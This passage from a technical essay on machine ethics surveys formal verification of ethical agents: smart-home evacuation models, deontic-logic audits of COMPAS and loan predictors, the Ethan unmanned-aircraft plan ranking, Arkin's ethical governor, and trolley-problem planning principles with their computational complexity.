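Here $\Box$ means "always", $\Diamond$ means "eventually", $B$ means that the agent has a stored belief, and $D$ means that it attempts an action. AJPF explored every sequence of changes between contexts such as day, night and fire, and proved the property for two agents, one utilitarian and one based on Kant's rule against using people merely as a means. The proofs did not cover an agent that uses double effect.

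The two agents behave differently in less urgent situations. If noisy children are disturbing a parent, the utilitarian agent switches on a games console to keep them quiet. The Kantian agent does so only if the parent is wrapping presents, because then the children benefit from the goal. If the parent just wants to watch television, the agent would be using the children as a means. Kant's rule can only forbid actions. On a quiet evening it permits both evacuating the house and turning on the lights, without ranking them, so Dennis and colleagues use the utilitarian program to choose among the permitted actions.

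The fire property is also weaker than it looks. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an agent that evacuates the house an hour late would satisfy it. Because $D$ covers attempts, an agent that orders everyone out in the dark, when nobody can see the way, would satisfy it too. A stricter property would require people to be out of the house within a fixed time.

Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to argue that approval from *stakeholders*, the people whose values the system should reflect, can't replace this work. Some researchers hope it can, reasoning that if stakeholders have approved the rules and utilities, the system is correct by construction. But each entry in the smart home's model looks reasonable: using electricity is slightly bad, safety is very good, and people need to see in order to leave. Someone could agree with every entry and, like the people who built the system, not notice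 that together the entries forbid an evacuation at night.

Stakeholders approve what goes into the program, but the fault appears only in its output. Their approval can't show that the code applies the theory correctly, since they haven't inspected every step of the computation. It also can't replace test scenarios, because people often discover what they object to only when they see a result. Model checking helps because it returns a counterexample, such as a fire at night, that someone with no training in logic can judge.

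Stakeholders still have to decide what the right result is. Dennis and colleagues also ask who gets consulted, who is left out, and when society's values should override the user's. Users may also change their values after installing the system. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns such changes could recheck itself against standard scenarios and alert someone if the new preferences conflict with those scenarios.

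### One action at a time

Juno holds the background facts fixed while it compares options, so it considers only states the agent can reach in a single action. The smart home example avoids this limit because turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation count as one option.

Suppose the house had to turn on the lights first and then evacuate everyone, and Juno evaluated each step separately. Even in the repaired model, turning on the lights would have a total of −1, because nobody would be any safer yet, so it would fail the fifth condition. Attempting an evacuation in the dark would have a total of 0 and fail as well. The house would again do nothing, although taking both steps would save everyone.

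A Juno agent's rules can store an obligation for a future moment, and a later action can discharge it. But the ethical verdict covers only one act and its consequences, not what the agent could do next. Turning on the lights is justified here only by the evacuation that follows, so a program would have to apply double effect to the whole plan. In the 2023 slides, Dennis lists reasoning over sequences of actions as an open question.

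### Checking the records of a trained predictor

Other researchers use formal verification to judge systems that don't choose actions in this sense. Many of them use *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. If $O\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is obligatory, then $\varphi$ is forbidden when $O\neg\varphi$ holds and permitted when it doesn't. *Deontic temporal logic* adds operators such as "always" and "eventually". Ghosh and Smith (2025) stay close to the earlier systems in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*. They classify an autonomous system's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and use a model checker to evaluate its "ethical decision making".

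Priya T.V. and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, apply the logic to two trained predictors. COMPAS estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and the other predicts whether to approve a loan. They wrote five ethical requirements for each and used Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, to compare the requirements with a dataset of people and outcomes. COMPAS failed three of its requirements, and the loan system failed two. Priya and Rao conclude that neither system is ethical, because an ethical system must meet all five.

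They define a fair system as one that doesn't consider sensitive attributes such as race or gender. A table of outcomes can't show what a predictor considered, so they had to translate the requirements into facts in the dataset. "The system considers sensitive attributes of this person" became "this person is African-American" for COMPAS and "this person is female" for loans. In several cases, the resulting formula tests something quite different from the requirement.

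| System | Requirement | What the formula tests in the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Assess people without using sensitive attributes | Everyone who is not African-American reoffended | Not satisfied |
| Loans | Give every applicant a decision | Every applicant was either approved or not approved | Satisfied |
| Loans | Treat similar applicants alike | Applicants with similar incomes and credit scores got the same result | Not satisfied |
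| Loans | Let rejected applicants appeal | Every rejected applicant was rejected | Satisfied |

The first test would fail for almost any group of defendants, however fair the predictor. The second and fourth can't fail, because the second is logically true and the fourth treats rejection as the sign that an applicant can appeal. Only the third tests something close to its requirement. Priya and Rao interpret its failure as a gender disparity, but gender isn't in the formula, and two applicants with similar finances might have differed in another relevant way.

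Priya T.V. and Rao also make limited use of time. Their procedure gives each person the same facts at every moment, so "always" adds nothing to a requirement. They acknowledge that they check recorded decisions rather than a model's internal workings, and that their results are not claims about deployed systems. They verify a set of separate predictions, and Nashed and colleagues contrasted systems that make such predictions with sequential decision making.

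*A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) applies the same kind of logic to a research project rather than a predictor. The project uses people's financial data to study mental health. Its rules for collecting the data and building models come partly from an ethics review and a data protection assessment.

### Ethical checks throughout development

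In Priya and Rao's design, a system that fails a check goes back for retraining. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose using formal ethical properties throughout development. They build on Alan Turing's idea of educating a "child machine" instead of programming an adult one, and on model raising, a recent proposal to teach a language model values from the beginning of training. They want to add explicit rules that a program can check.

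Each rule has a priority, and some rules are strict. To compare two actions, the program first rejects any action that breaks a strict rule, provided another action doesn't. It then counts violations at each priority level:

$$V_{\Pi}(a) = \text{number of rules with priority } \Pi \text{ that action } a \text{ violates}.$$

Starting from the highest priority, the program finds the first level where the two actions' violation counts differ and prefers the action with fewer violations there. If the counts are the same at every level, it reports that the rules don't favor either action, so that a person can decide or add a rule.

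In one example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth would endanger a life, which violates a rule with priority 100. Lying violates a truthfulness rule with priority 50, so the program selects the lie, even though the rules contain no exception for lying to attackers. Double effect could forbid the lie, because the attacker's false belief is the means of saving the victim, just as Mr Smith's false belief was the means to his health. The priority method would also require evacuating the smart home, since protecting life ranks above saving electricity however the two are connected.

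The method treats each rule as either broken or not, so endangering one person counts the same as endangering a hundred. The program also relies on a person or another program to recognise that a real action is manipulative or dangerous. Drechsler and Plump accept that if actions are described wrongly, comparing them correctly can still lead to a bad result.

They suggest using these comparisons in training, by turning the verdicts into examples of good and bad behaviour, rewarding a model for satisfying the rules, or using undecided cases as harder training examples. So far they have built only the comparison, in a short C program, and they report no experiment that used it to train a model. Their program filters candidate actions, much as the robots' ethical components do, although they say they want to avoid adding another filter of that kind.

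They also outline rules for whole sequences of events, for example that a person must authorise a dangerous action before the agent takes it, or that help must arrive within two steps of a threat to life. The program would compare sequences by the same priorities as single acts. It would rank a sequence that discloses only the necessary medical details and brings help in time above one that keeps those details private but brings no help. Under the authorisation rule, whether a dangerous action is acceptable can depend on an earlier step. Juno's model of a single act can represent this only if someone has added that step to the background facts.

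## An unmanned aircraft that chooses the least unethical plan

Drechsler and Plump's comparison, which counts violations from the highest priority down, has a precedent in work on unmanned aircraft. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes Ethan, a language for programming BDI agents that control such aircraft. In this paper, an ethical decision is a choice among ready-made plans, each labelled with the moral concerns it might violate.

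Dennis and colleagues' motive was certification, the process by which a regulator approves an aircraft for use. Regulators assume that a human pilot will break the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for aircraft, if necessary to save lives, but they can't assume this of a program. The researchers therefore wanted to prove, for example, that the aircraft "will never choose to do something dangerous unless it has no other option".

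### Concerns and their ranks

The designers start with four abstract concerns, from most to least serious: not to harm people, not to harm animals, not to damage the aircraft, and not to damage property. The agent can't apply these concerns until someone specifies what would violate them in a given situation. For example, moving ten metres to the left may injure somebody when the aircraft is on the ground but is probably harmless in the air.

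The designers therefore write a separate list of concrete concerns for each *context*. In the prototype, a context is a phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing. Each entry has the form $E(c, \varphi, i)$, where $c$ is the context, $\varphi$ is a concern that applies in it, and $i$ is a rank. A higher rank means a more serious violation.

Like the program by Drechsler and Plump, the agent compares two options at the highest rank where their violation counts differ. If $n_i(p)$ is the number of concerns of rank $i$ that plan $p$ violates, then $p$ is more ethical than $q$ when

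$$n_k(p) < n_k(q), \quad \text{where } k = \max\{\,i : n_i(p) \neq n_i(q)\,\}.$$

Two plans are equally ethical if they have the same number of violations at every rank. No number of minor violations can outweigh one more serious violation. The agent ignores how badly a plan violates a concern. All the concerns apply at once, unlike contrary-to-duty obligations.

### When the agent uses the ranking

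For most of a flight, the agent doesn't use the ranking. It selects plans from its library, and Dennis and colleagues assume that these are ethical by default and that engineers have already verified that they follow the Rules of the Air. The agent asks an external planner for new plans only if no library plan applies or the one it tried doesn't seem to be working. Dennis calls this "Ethical Reasoning as a Fall Back" in the slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* (2021).

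Dennis and Fisher (2018) explain this division in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. Engineers can test or verify normal operation in advance, but an emergency may call for planning or machine learning, whose output is much harder to verify. If the aircraft uses the planner only in emergencies, it spends most of its time following plans that someone has already checked.

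The drawback is that the agent never evaluates a library plan ethically. It breaks the Rules of the Air only after the plans that obey them have failed or no longer apply, whereas a human pilot might skip a lawful manoeuvre they could see was hopeless.

When the agent does call the planner, it sends its goal and the list of concerns for the current context. The planner returns several plans, each labelled with the concerns it risks violating, and the agent ranks them. If the agent also sent the ranks, the planner could return only the best plan, but Dennis and colleagues preferred to keep the ranking private.

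### Brake failure on the runway

Dennis and colleagues based three test scenarios on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, the unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. Runway lights line both sides, and an airport worker has strayed into the area on the right. The planner returns three plans.

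| Plan | Concerns at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft, collision with airport hardware | 1, 2 |
| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft, collision with a person | 1, 3 |
| Continue straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft | 4 |

Only the third plan has a violation at rank 4, so it is the worst of the three even though it violates just one concern. Of the other two, only turning right has a violation at rank 3. The agent therefore turns left, even though this will break some lights and may damage the aircraft.

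These ranks don't quite follow the abstract list, in which damage to the aircraft is worse than damage to property. Here the aircraft has rank 1 and the runway lights have the worse rank of 2. Swapping the two ranks wouldn't affect the choice, but the mismatch shows that the designers set the concrete ranks by hand instead of deriving them from the abstract ones.

The sample code printed with the scenario gives the four ranks in reverse, with 4 for damage to the unmanned aircraft and 1 for hitting the manned aircraft. Under the plan order defined above, an agent with those ranks would continue straight into the manned aircraft.

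### An erratic intruder and a low fuel tank

In another scenario, the aircraft is cruising when an intruder approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the agent turns right, but the intruder is still on a collision course. The library has no other plan for this situation, so the agent calls the planner.

The planner returns three options. Turning left violates the turn-right rule (rank 2). Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing risks the same collision, a collision with objects on the ground (rank 3), and a breach of the rule against flying below 500 feet (rank 2). The agent turns left. When the intruder matches that turn too, the agent returns to base, which avoids the collision.

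In the third scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site.

| Landing site | Concerns at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure, objects on the ground, low-flying rule, own aircraft | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Field with people | People, low-flying rule | 5, 2 |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure, low-flying rule | 4, 2 |

The field with people is the only option with a violation at rank 5, so the agent rules it out first. The other two tie at rank 4. Of these, only the first field has a violation at rank 3, because of the power lines, so the agent lands on the road.

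This result depends on how finely the designers divide the concerns. When Dennis and Fisher returned to the scenario in 2024, they used only the four abstract concerns. The field with power lines and the road then have the same label, "do not damage property", so they rank as equally ethical in the plan order.

### What the model checker proved

Dennis and colleagues used the model checker AJPF to verify the agent in the intruder scenario. They let the intruder appear or disappear at any point so that AJPF would explore every order in which the agent might try the plans and the plans might succeed or fail.

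The property is that if the chosen plan violates a concern, every plan the agent hasn't yet tried violates a concern at least as serious. With $V(p)$ for the set of concerns that plan $p$ violates and $r(\varphi)$ for the rank of concern $\varphi$, this is

$$\Box\,\bigl(\text{chosen}(p) \wedge \varphi \in V(p) \Rightarrow \forall q \in \text{untried}\;\, \exists \psi \in V(q) : r(\psi) \geq r(\varphi)\bigr).$$

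They checked it as four formulas, one for each concern. The formula for a collision with another aircraft, $\varphi_4$, is

$$\Box\,\bigl(B\,\text{concern}(\varphi_4) \Rightarrow B\,\text{others\_violate}(\{\varphi_4\})\bigr),$$

where $B$ again marks a stored belief. The agent may choose a plan that risks such a collision only if all the untried plans risk one too. For a collision with objects on the ground, $\varphi_3$, the set on the right is $\{\varphi_3, \varphi_4\}$, because a plan that risks either outcome is at least as bad.

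AJPF proved all four formulas. Each check explored 54 model states and took between 21 and 25 seconds.

The four formulas don't capture the whole plan order, however. If the left turn failed and the agent attempted the emergency landing before returning to base, it would break the plan order, since the landing violates two extra concerns. But all four formulas would still hold, because returning to base also risks a collision with an aircraft, and no concern is more serious than that. Dennis and colleagues note that more formulas of the same kind could establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan.

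Checking formulas like these could also reveal mistakes like the reversed ranks in the brake scenario. An agent with those ranks would drive at the manned aircraft even though two untried plans carried no risk of hitting it, so the formula for that concern would fail. The check works because whoever writes the formulas has to list the more serious concerns again, separately from the ranks in the program.

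AJPF's property language could not refer to ethical concerns, so Dennis and colleagues made the agent store extra beliefs about which plans it had tried and what each violated. They considered this undesirable because beliefs added only for verification can affect how the program runs.

The journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), reports a proof that the agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". Dennis and Slavkovik explain in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018) that the team obtained a more general result by replacing the planner with a random component that could label its plans with any combination of concerns. AJPF explored all the combinations, so the result also covers emergencies that had not been written down as scenarios, provided that they involve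 the same concerns.

Dennis lists two other ways the aircraft proofs varied the situation. One kept the plans and their labels fixed but changed which plans were available, and the team used this to check when the aircraft would land on a road. The other kept the plans fixed and changed whether they succeeded.

### Labels, contexts and scale

All of these proofs assume the labels are correct. If the planner fails to detect people in a field, the agent may land there and still satisfy every formula. Dennis and colleagues wrote the plans and labels for each scenario by hand rather than building a general planner, and at least one label seems to be missing. The brake scenario has runway lights on both sides, but only the left turn has a label for hitting airport hardware. Adding it to the right turn wouldn't change the agent's choice, but the model checker couldn't detect that it was missing.

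The labels also leave out probability. A plan gets the same label whether it has a remote chance of hitting a person or is almost certain to, so the agent might reject a large field with one person at the far edge and land on a road where it was sure to cause serious damage. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand how far such labels need to include severity and uncertainty.

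They compare Ethan with GenEth, a program by Anderson and Anderson that learns from the judgements of professional ethicists. GenEth scores each option on several ethical features, such as privacy and safety, and uses the differences between the scores. Unlike Ethan, it can therefore treat a large loss of privacy differently from a small one.

Researchers have since developed rankings that include some of this information. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), each rule has a measure of how badly an outcome violates it, so a car that goes slightly over the speed limit can score better than one that goes far over it. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked against each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the method to uncertain outcomes and treats a complete priority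 order, the kind Ethan uses, as a special case.

Partial rankings matter because Ethan's designers assumed they knew every context in advance and that the aircraft would be in only one at a time. If two contexts overlap, their rankings may not combine into a complete one. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, $\varphi_2$ ranks above $\varphi_1$ in one context and $\varphi_3$ ranks above $\varphi_1$ in another. Neither ranking includes both $\varphi_2$ and $\varphi_3$, so the agent can't choose between a plan that violates one and a plan that violates the other. A rulebook can leave the two unranked, but someone still has to decide what the aircraft should do.

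For unfamiliar contexts, the paper suggests that the aircraft could send its abstract concerns to a separate program that represents the place it has entered. That program would reply with the concrete outcomes that would violate each concern there. The paper leaves this for future work, along with whether the verification would scale to problems larger than the intruder scenario, which has only four concerns and three emergency plans.

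### Ranking violations or forbidding them

Ethan treats its concerns as *soft constraints*, which the agent may violate if every alternative is worse. A *hard constraint* rules out an action regardless of the alternatives. The best-known system with hard constraints in this field is the *ethical governor* that Ronald Arkin and his colleagues designed for autonomous weapons. Dennis and Fisher note that researchers generally credit it as the first working program for ethical reasoning.

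The governor intercepts any lethal action that the weapon's control system proposes. It turns information about the situation into logical statements and checks them against prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the action violates a prohibition, or if no obligation requires it, the governor blocks it. In one simulation, an armed aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its authorised target area. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property, which the laws of war protect.

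If an action passes this test, the governor then searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with as little collateral damage as possible. It allows more damage when the target is more important. In another simulation, it approved an attack on a convoy from a position that spared a hospital and an apartment building but might have killed people in a taxi.

Dennis and colleagues cite Turilli's argument for hard constraints. People can break an ethical rule and face punishment, but the threat of punishment has no effect on a machine, so its designers have to block unethical actions in advance.

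The governor can forbid an action because the weapon has an acceptable default, not firing, but the aircraft with failed brakes has no such default. Each of its three plans violates a concern, so a governor that treated all four concerns as prohibitions would reject every plan. The aircraft would then keep rolling towards the manned aircraft, the worst of the three outcomes. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) contrasts Ethan with systems that classify each choice only as ethical or not, since Ethan can still choose when all its options are unethical.

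A corresponding weakness of a soft ranking is that it never completely excludes an action. A weapon that used Ethan's plan order would hold its fire as long as holding fire had no label. But if the designers added a concern about leaving friendly troops unprotected and ranked it above damage to hospitals, the weapon might attack a hospital, which the governor would still prohibit.

Drechsler and Plump combine the two approaches. In their examples, non-discrimination is a strict rule that no amount of convenience can outweigh, while most other rules are soft. If every option broke a strict rule, the strict rules would exclude none of them, so the aircraft would still have an option.

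### Does it matter how the harm comes about?

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) object that Ethan's method doesn't distinguish between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. They add that the method appears to be consequentialist because it judges plans by their ultimate consequences, even though ranking principles looks like deontology.

The first objection is correct. Suppose the aircraft with failed brakes could stop either by turning onto soft grass where a worker is standing or by steering into an occupied service vehicle. Both plans would have the labels "damage to own aircraft" and "collision with a person", so Ethan would treat them as equally ethical. The principle of double effect, which the smart home in the previous example applied, distinguishes between them because only the second plan relies on the collision to stop the aircraft.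 The grass would stop it even if nobody were there.

However, the distinction makes no difference in the brake scenario as published. The left turn avoids the manned aircraft by taking the unmanned one off the runway, and it would do so even if there were no lights to break, so the damage is a side effect. The damage to the road in the low-fuel scenario is also a side effect, because it does nothing to help the aircraft land.

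Designers could also add a concern such as "do not use harm to a person as a means" and give it a high rank. The plan order would need no changes, but the planner would need a causal model to determine when the label applies. The concern would still be only a soft constraint, so Ethan would choose a plan that used harm to a person as a means if every other plan were labelled with something worse, whereas double effect would forbid it.

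The charge of consequentialism is less convincing. Dennis and Slavkovik describe Ethan as based on Ross's prima facie duties, and some of its concerns are about acts. For example, turning left violates the turn-right rule even if it harms nobody. But Ethan's ranking is more rigid than Ross's theory, in which the circumstances determine which duty gives way. Ethan's ranks can change only when the aircraft enters a new context.

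### Trying another plan after a failure

Ethan records which plans it has tried for the current goal and excludes them from its next choice. In the intruder scenario, it therefore moves from the right turn to the left turn and then to returning to base. This prevents it from switching back and forth between two plans, as the e-puck robot did between two humans. The rule is crude because the agent won't repeat a plan for the same goal even if the situation has changed. If the intruder moved so that a right turn would now avoid it, the agent would still exclude the right turn.

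The record affects only which plans are available. When Ethan compares those plans, it ignores the violations it has already committed, so it does not rank a plan higher for repairing earlier damage.

The agent also doesn't consider what happens if its chosen plan fails. It turns left first because rank 2 is lower than rank 4. That is sensible if the left turn is likely to work, but if the turn is almost certain to fail, the aircraft violates the turn-right rule for nothing and then has to return to base anyway, with less time to avoid the intruder. The agent would also choose the left turn over a plan that reached safety at once by violating a rank 3 concern, even if a failed left turn would leave only plans that risk a collision.

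Comparing whole plans doesn't solve this problem, partly because the plans are short. In the published code, each emergency plan is a single command to follow a route, such as "turn left", which the aircraft's control system carries out. A planner that could predict the intruder's response might label the left turn with the risk of a later collision. Ethan would then take that risk into account, but the planner would have done the sequential reasoning.

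## The trolley problem as a planning task

Ethan, the aircraft program, compares plans by labels that someone else has attached. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner and colleagues calculate a plan's outcome from a model of its actions, then decide whether the plan as a whole is permissible. They do this after a planner has produced the plan and before the agent takes the first action.

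They argue that applying an ethical principle to each action separately isn't enough. A utilitarian agent that did this could never accept a temporary loss, even one necessary for a much larger gain later. The smart home would have this problem if it had to turn on the lights before it could evacuate anyone.

### Actions, outside events and utilities

A planning task has four components, $\Pi = \langle V, A, s_0, s_\star \rangle$. $V$ is a set of variables, each with a finite list of possible values. A *fact* assigns a value to one variable, such as "the lever is on the left", and a state contains one fact for every variable. The starting state is $s_0$, and $s_\star$ lists the facts that make up the goal.

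Each action in the set $A$ has preconditions and effects, and its effects can depend on the current state. For example, pulling a lever moves it to the left if it is on the right, and vice versa. The agent chooses some of the actions, and the others are outside events that happen automatically at fixed times if their preconditions hold. The agent can also choose an empty action, which changes nothing, to wait while events unfold.

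As in HERA, the modeller then gives a utility to every fact and to every action the agent can choose, with negative numbers for bad ones. The value of a plan's outcome is the sum of the utilities of all the facts in its final state $s_n$:

$$u(s_n) = \sum_{f \in s_n} u(f).$$

This sum excludes the utilities of the actions themselves. Lindner and colleagues keep them separate so that the model can represent the deontological view that some acts are wrong whatever their effects. A modeller may rate an action as neutral when all its effects are bad.

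### The lever and the footbridge

They test their definitions on the trolley problem, a thought experiment from moral philosophy. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley and he will die. In both versions one person dies instead of five, but many people who would accept pulling the lever object to pushing the man.

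The lever model has variables for the lever, the trolley's position, the five people and the one person. The trolley's movement is an outside event that occurs at times 1 and 2. At time 1, the trolley enters whichever track the lever selects, and at time 2 it kills whoever is there. The bystander therefore has to pull the lever at time 0 to save the five. The footbridge model has only two variables, one for the big man and one for the five. If the man is still on the bridge at time 1, the five die.

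In both models, the goal is for the five to be alive. Their survival has a utility of 5 and their deaths −5, while the single person's survival has a utility of 1 and his death −1. The final utilities are

$$u(\text{act}) = 5 - 1 = 4, \qquad u(\text{do nothing}) = -5 + 1 = -4.$$

These totals are the same for the lever and footbridge cases, but Lindner and colleagues give pulling a lever a utility of 0 and pushing someone a utility of −1.

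### Six principles for plans

Each of the six principles sorts plans into permissible and impermissible ones:

- **Deontological:** no action in the plan has a negative utility.
- **Utilitarian:** no reachable state has a higher utility than the plan's final state.
- **Do-no-harm:** every bad fact in the final state would still be there if the agent left out any part of the plan.
- **Asimovian:** no other course of action would avoid any of the bad facts in the final state.
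- **Do-no-instrumental-harm:** no bad fact in the final state is a means to a goal.
- **Double effect:** the plan satisfies the deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm principles, at least one goal is good, no goal is bad, and the final utility is above 0.

Doing nothing isn't strictly a plan in these examples, because it doesn't reach the goal of saving the five, but the definitions give a result for it too.

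| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Utilitarian | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Do-no-harm | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Asimovian | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
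| Double effect | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |

Acting has a utility of 4 and doing nothing has a utility of −4, so the utilitarian principle permits acting in both cases and forbids doing nothing. The do-no-harm principle forbids acting, because the one person would live if the agent left out its only action. This principle always permits doing nothing, since an empty plan has no actions to leave out.

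The Asimovian principle, named after Asimov's first law, rules out every option, because whatever the agent does, somebody dies whom another choice would have saved. The principle doesn't rank the forbidden options, so an agent that relied on it alone, unlike Ethan, would have no basis for choosing.

Three of the principles permit pulling and forbid pushing, but for different reasons. The deontological principle forbids pushing only because the modeller gave that action a utility of −1, and would permit it if the utility were 0. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle would forbid pushing even then, because the man's death is the means of stopping the trolley. The principle of double effect forbids pushing for both reasons.

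The finding that the man's death is a means depends on how the model represents him. A single fact, "dead on the track", records both his location and his death. If the program deletes that fact from the effects of pushing, he stays on the bridge and the five die. If the modeller instead used one variable for his location and another for whether he is alive, deleting only his death would leave him alive on the track, where his body would still stop the trolley. His death would then be a side effect, and the do-no-instrumental-harm principle would permit pushing. The same problem of closeness arose with the smart home's lights, and evaluating whole plans doesn't solve it.

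### Leaving out parts of a plan

To apply the do-no-harm principle, the program simulates what would have happened if the agent had carried out only some of the plan. It replaces a subset of the actions with empty ones. If this makes a later action impossible, the program skips that action too and continues.

Comparing the full plan with doing nothing would miss some harms. Suppose an obstacle is blocking a footpath, and the model counts a blocked path as bad. A robot moves the obstacle to get through and then puts it back. The path would also have been blocked if the robot had done nothing. But if the robot had left out only the last action, the path would be clear, so the do-no-harm principle forbids the plan.

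The program tests whether a fact is a means to a goal in a similar way, but deletes effects instead of whole actions. A fact $f$ is a means to a goal $g$ if the plan achieves $g$, but would not if some subset of the plan's actions no longer produced $f$.

Lindner and colleagues explain the need for subsets with a plan that switches on an electric light and also lights a candle. The goal is to make an object in the room visible. If the program deletes "the room is illuminated" from the effects of only one of these actions, the other still illuminates the room. Deleting it from the effects of both leaves the object invisible, which shows that the illumination was a means.

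Deleting the effect everywhere wouldn't always work either. Suppose a plan presses a toggle switch twice. The light ends up in the same state with both presses as with neither, so the presses would appear to make no difference. But deleting only one changes the result, so the program has to consider every subset of the presses.

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) sketches an earlier way to apply double effect to classical planning without this simulation. It defines one effect as a means to another if the first is a precondition of an action that comes before the action producing the second. Lindner and colleagues object with the example of a robot that announces tea, serves Bob and then serves Alice. The robot can serve Bob only if he wants tea, and it serves Alice afterwards, so the definition makes Bob's desire for tea a means to Alice getting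 tea. Under the test that deletes effects, his desire isn't a means to that goal, because if he didn't want tea, the robot would skip him and still serve Alice.

Trying every subset handles duplicate causes only when they are all in the agent's own plan. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) describes a village whose drinking water comes from a river. Two factories, each controlled by its own automated agent, discharge waste at the same time. Either discharge alone would pollute the water too much for the treatment plant to handle. If one factory hadn't started production, the village would still have no water, so on a but-for test neither factory caused the harm. Under the do-no-harm principle for plans, each agent's plan would be permissible if the model treated the other factory as an outside event.

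Sarmiento and colleagues use a different test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed for liability cases. A condition is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result and would not have been sufficient without that condition. By this test, both factories caused the shortage. If one had started hours earlier and already made the water unusable, only that factory would count as a cause. Sarmiento and colleagues have translated the test into a logic program for models in which several events can happen at once.

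### How hard it is to check a plan

Lindner and colleagues also work out the worst-case computation each principle requires. This depends mainly on what the program has to compare the plan with. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) calls an ethical evaluation *local* if it depends only on the choices actually made, and *global* if it also depends on what else the agent could have done. The deontological principle is local. The other principles differ in how many alternatives they require the program to consider.

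| Principle | What the program must examine | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Each action in the plan | Polynomial time |
| Do-no-harm | The plan with any subset of actions left out | co-NP-complete |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm, double effect | The plan with any subset of effects deleted | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian, Asimovian | Everything the agent could do instead | PSPACE-complete |

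To apply the deontological principle, the program scans the plan once for a negative utility, so the running time grows in proportion to the plan's length.

For a problem in *co-NP*, every "no" has a short proof. To show that a plan violates the do-no-harm principle, one can name a bad fact and a list of actions whose omission would avoid it, then check this with one simulation. A "yes" may have no short proof, because the program has to establish that omitting any subset of the actions would still not avoid the harm, and a plan with $n$ actions has $2^n$ subsets. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP, and all known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

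The proof that checking is this hard translates 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a plan. 3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three conditions and at least one must hold. In the plan, each variable has an action that makes it true, and leaving out that action keeps it false. Further actions mark the clauses that hold. A harm is present from the start. The second-to-last action removes it if every clause is marked, and the last action brings it back. The agent can therefore avoid the harm exactly when it could satisfy every clause by leaving out the last action and any variable actions needed to make the right variables false. A fast method for checking all plans would therefore solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly.

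The proof for do-no-instrumental-harm is similar, but uses deleted effects instead of deleted actions. Double effect has the same complexity because it includes do-no-instrumental-harm as one of its conditions, and its other conditions are quick to check.

*PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Deciding whether a planning task has a solution is among the hardest of these problems. Lindner and colleagues show how to decide this with a utilitarian check. They take an arbitrary planning task and add two new facts, each worth 1, while everything else is worth 0. The agent can make the first fact true immediately, but the second only after achieving the original goal. A plan that makes only the first fact true has a utility of 1, and it is permissible exactly when the original goal is unreachable.

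The proof for the Asimovian principle is more direct. If failing to reach a goal counts as a harm, then doing nothing is permissible only if the goal already holds or no plan can achieve it. In the other direction, the program can check a plan by using a planner to test, for each harm in the final state, whether any course of action avoids it.

In practice, these checks are harder than the co-NP ones because even showing that a plan is impermissible may require a long search. The do-no-harm check involves only shortened versions of the plan, but under utilitarianism the better alternative may be a different and much longer plan. With 30 yes-or-no facts, there can be more than a billion states to search. The utilitarian definition also counts reachable states in which the agent hasn't achieved its goal, so a robot's plan to fetch coffee is impermissible if the robot could do more good without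 fetching it.

### Cats, crates and trains

These are worst-case results, and the trolley cases are trivial to compute because each plan has only one action. In *Moral Planning*, a student project at the University of Freiburg, Benninger (2018) tested the do-no-harm principle on longer plans, using a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. Benninger added cats, which die if the player or a crate moves onto their square, and trains, which crash if a crate is on the track when they pass.

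In one puzzle, an ordinary planner found a solution with a cost of 5 that killed the cat. The lowest-cost permissible solution that Benninger's programs found had a cost of 22. A program that checked only finished plans found it in less than a second. A second puzzle was identical except that a train crashed at the first time step whatever the player did. The same program found a solution with the same cost, but took between 13 and 15 minutes.

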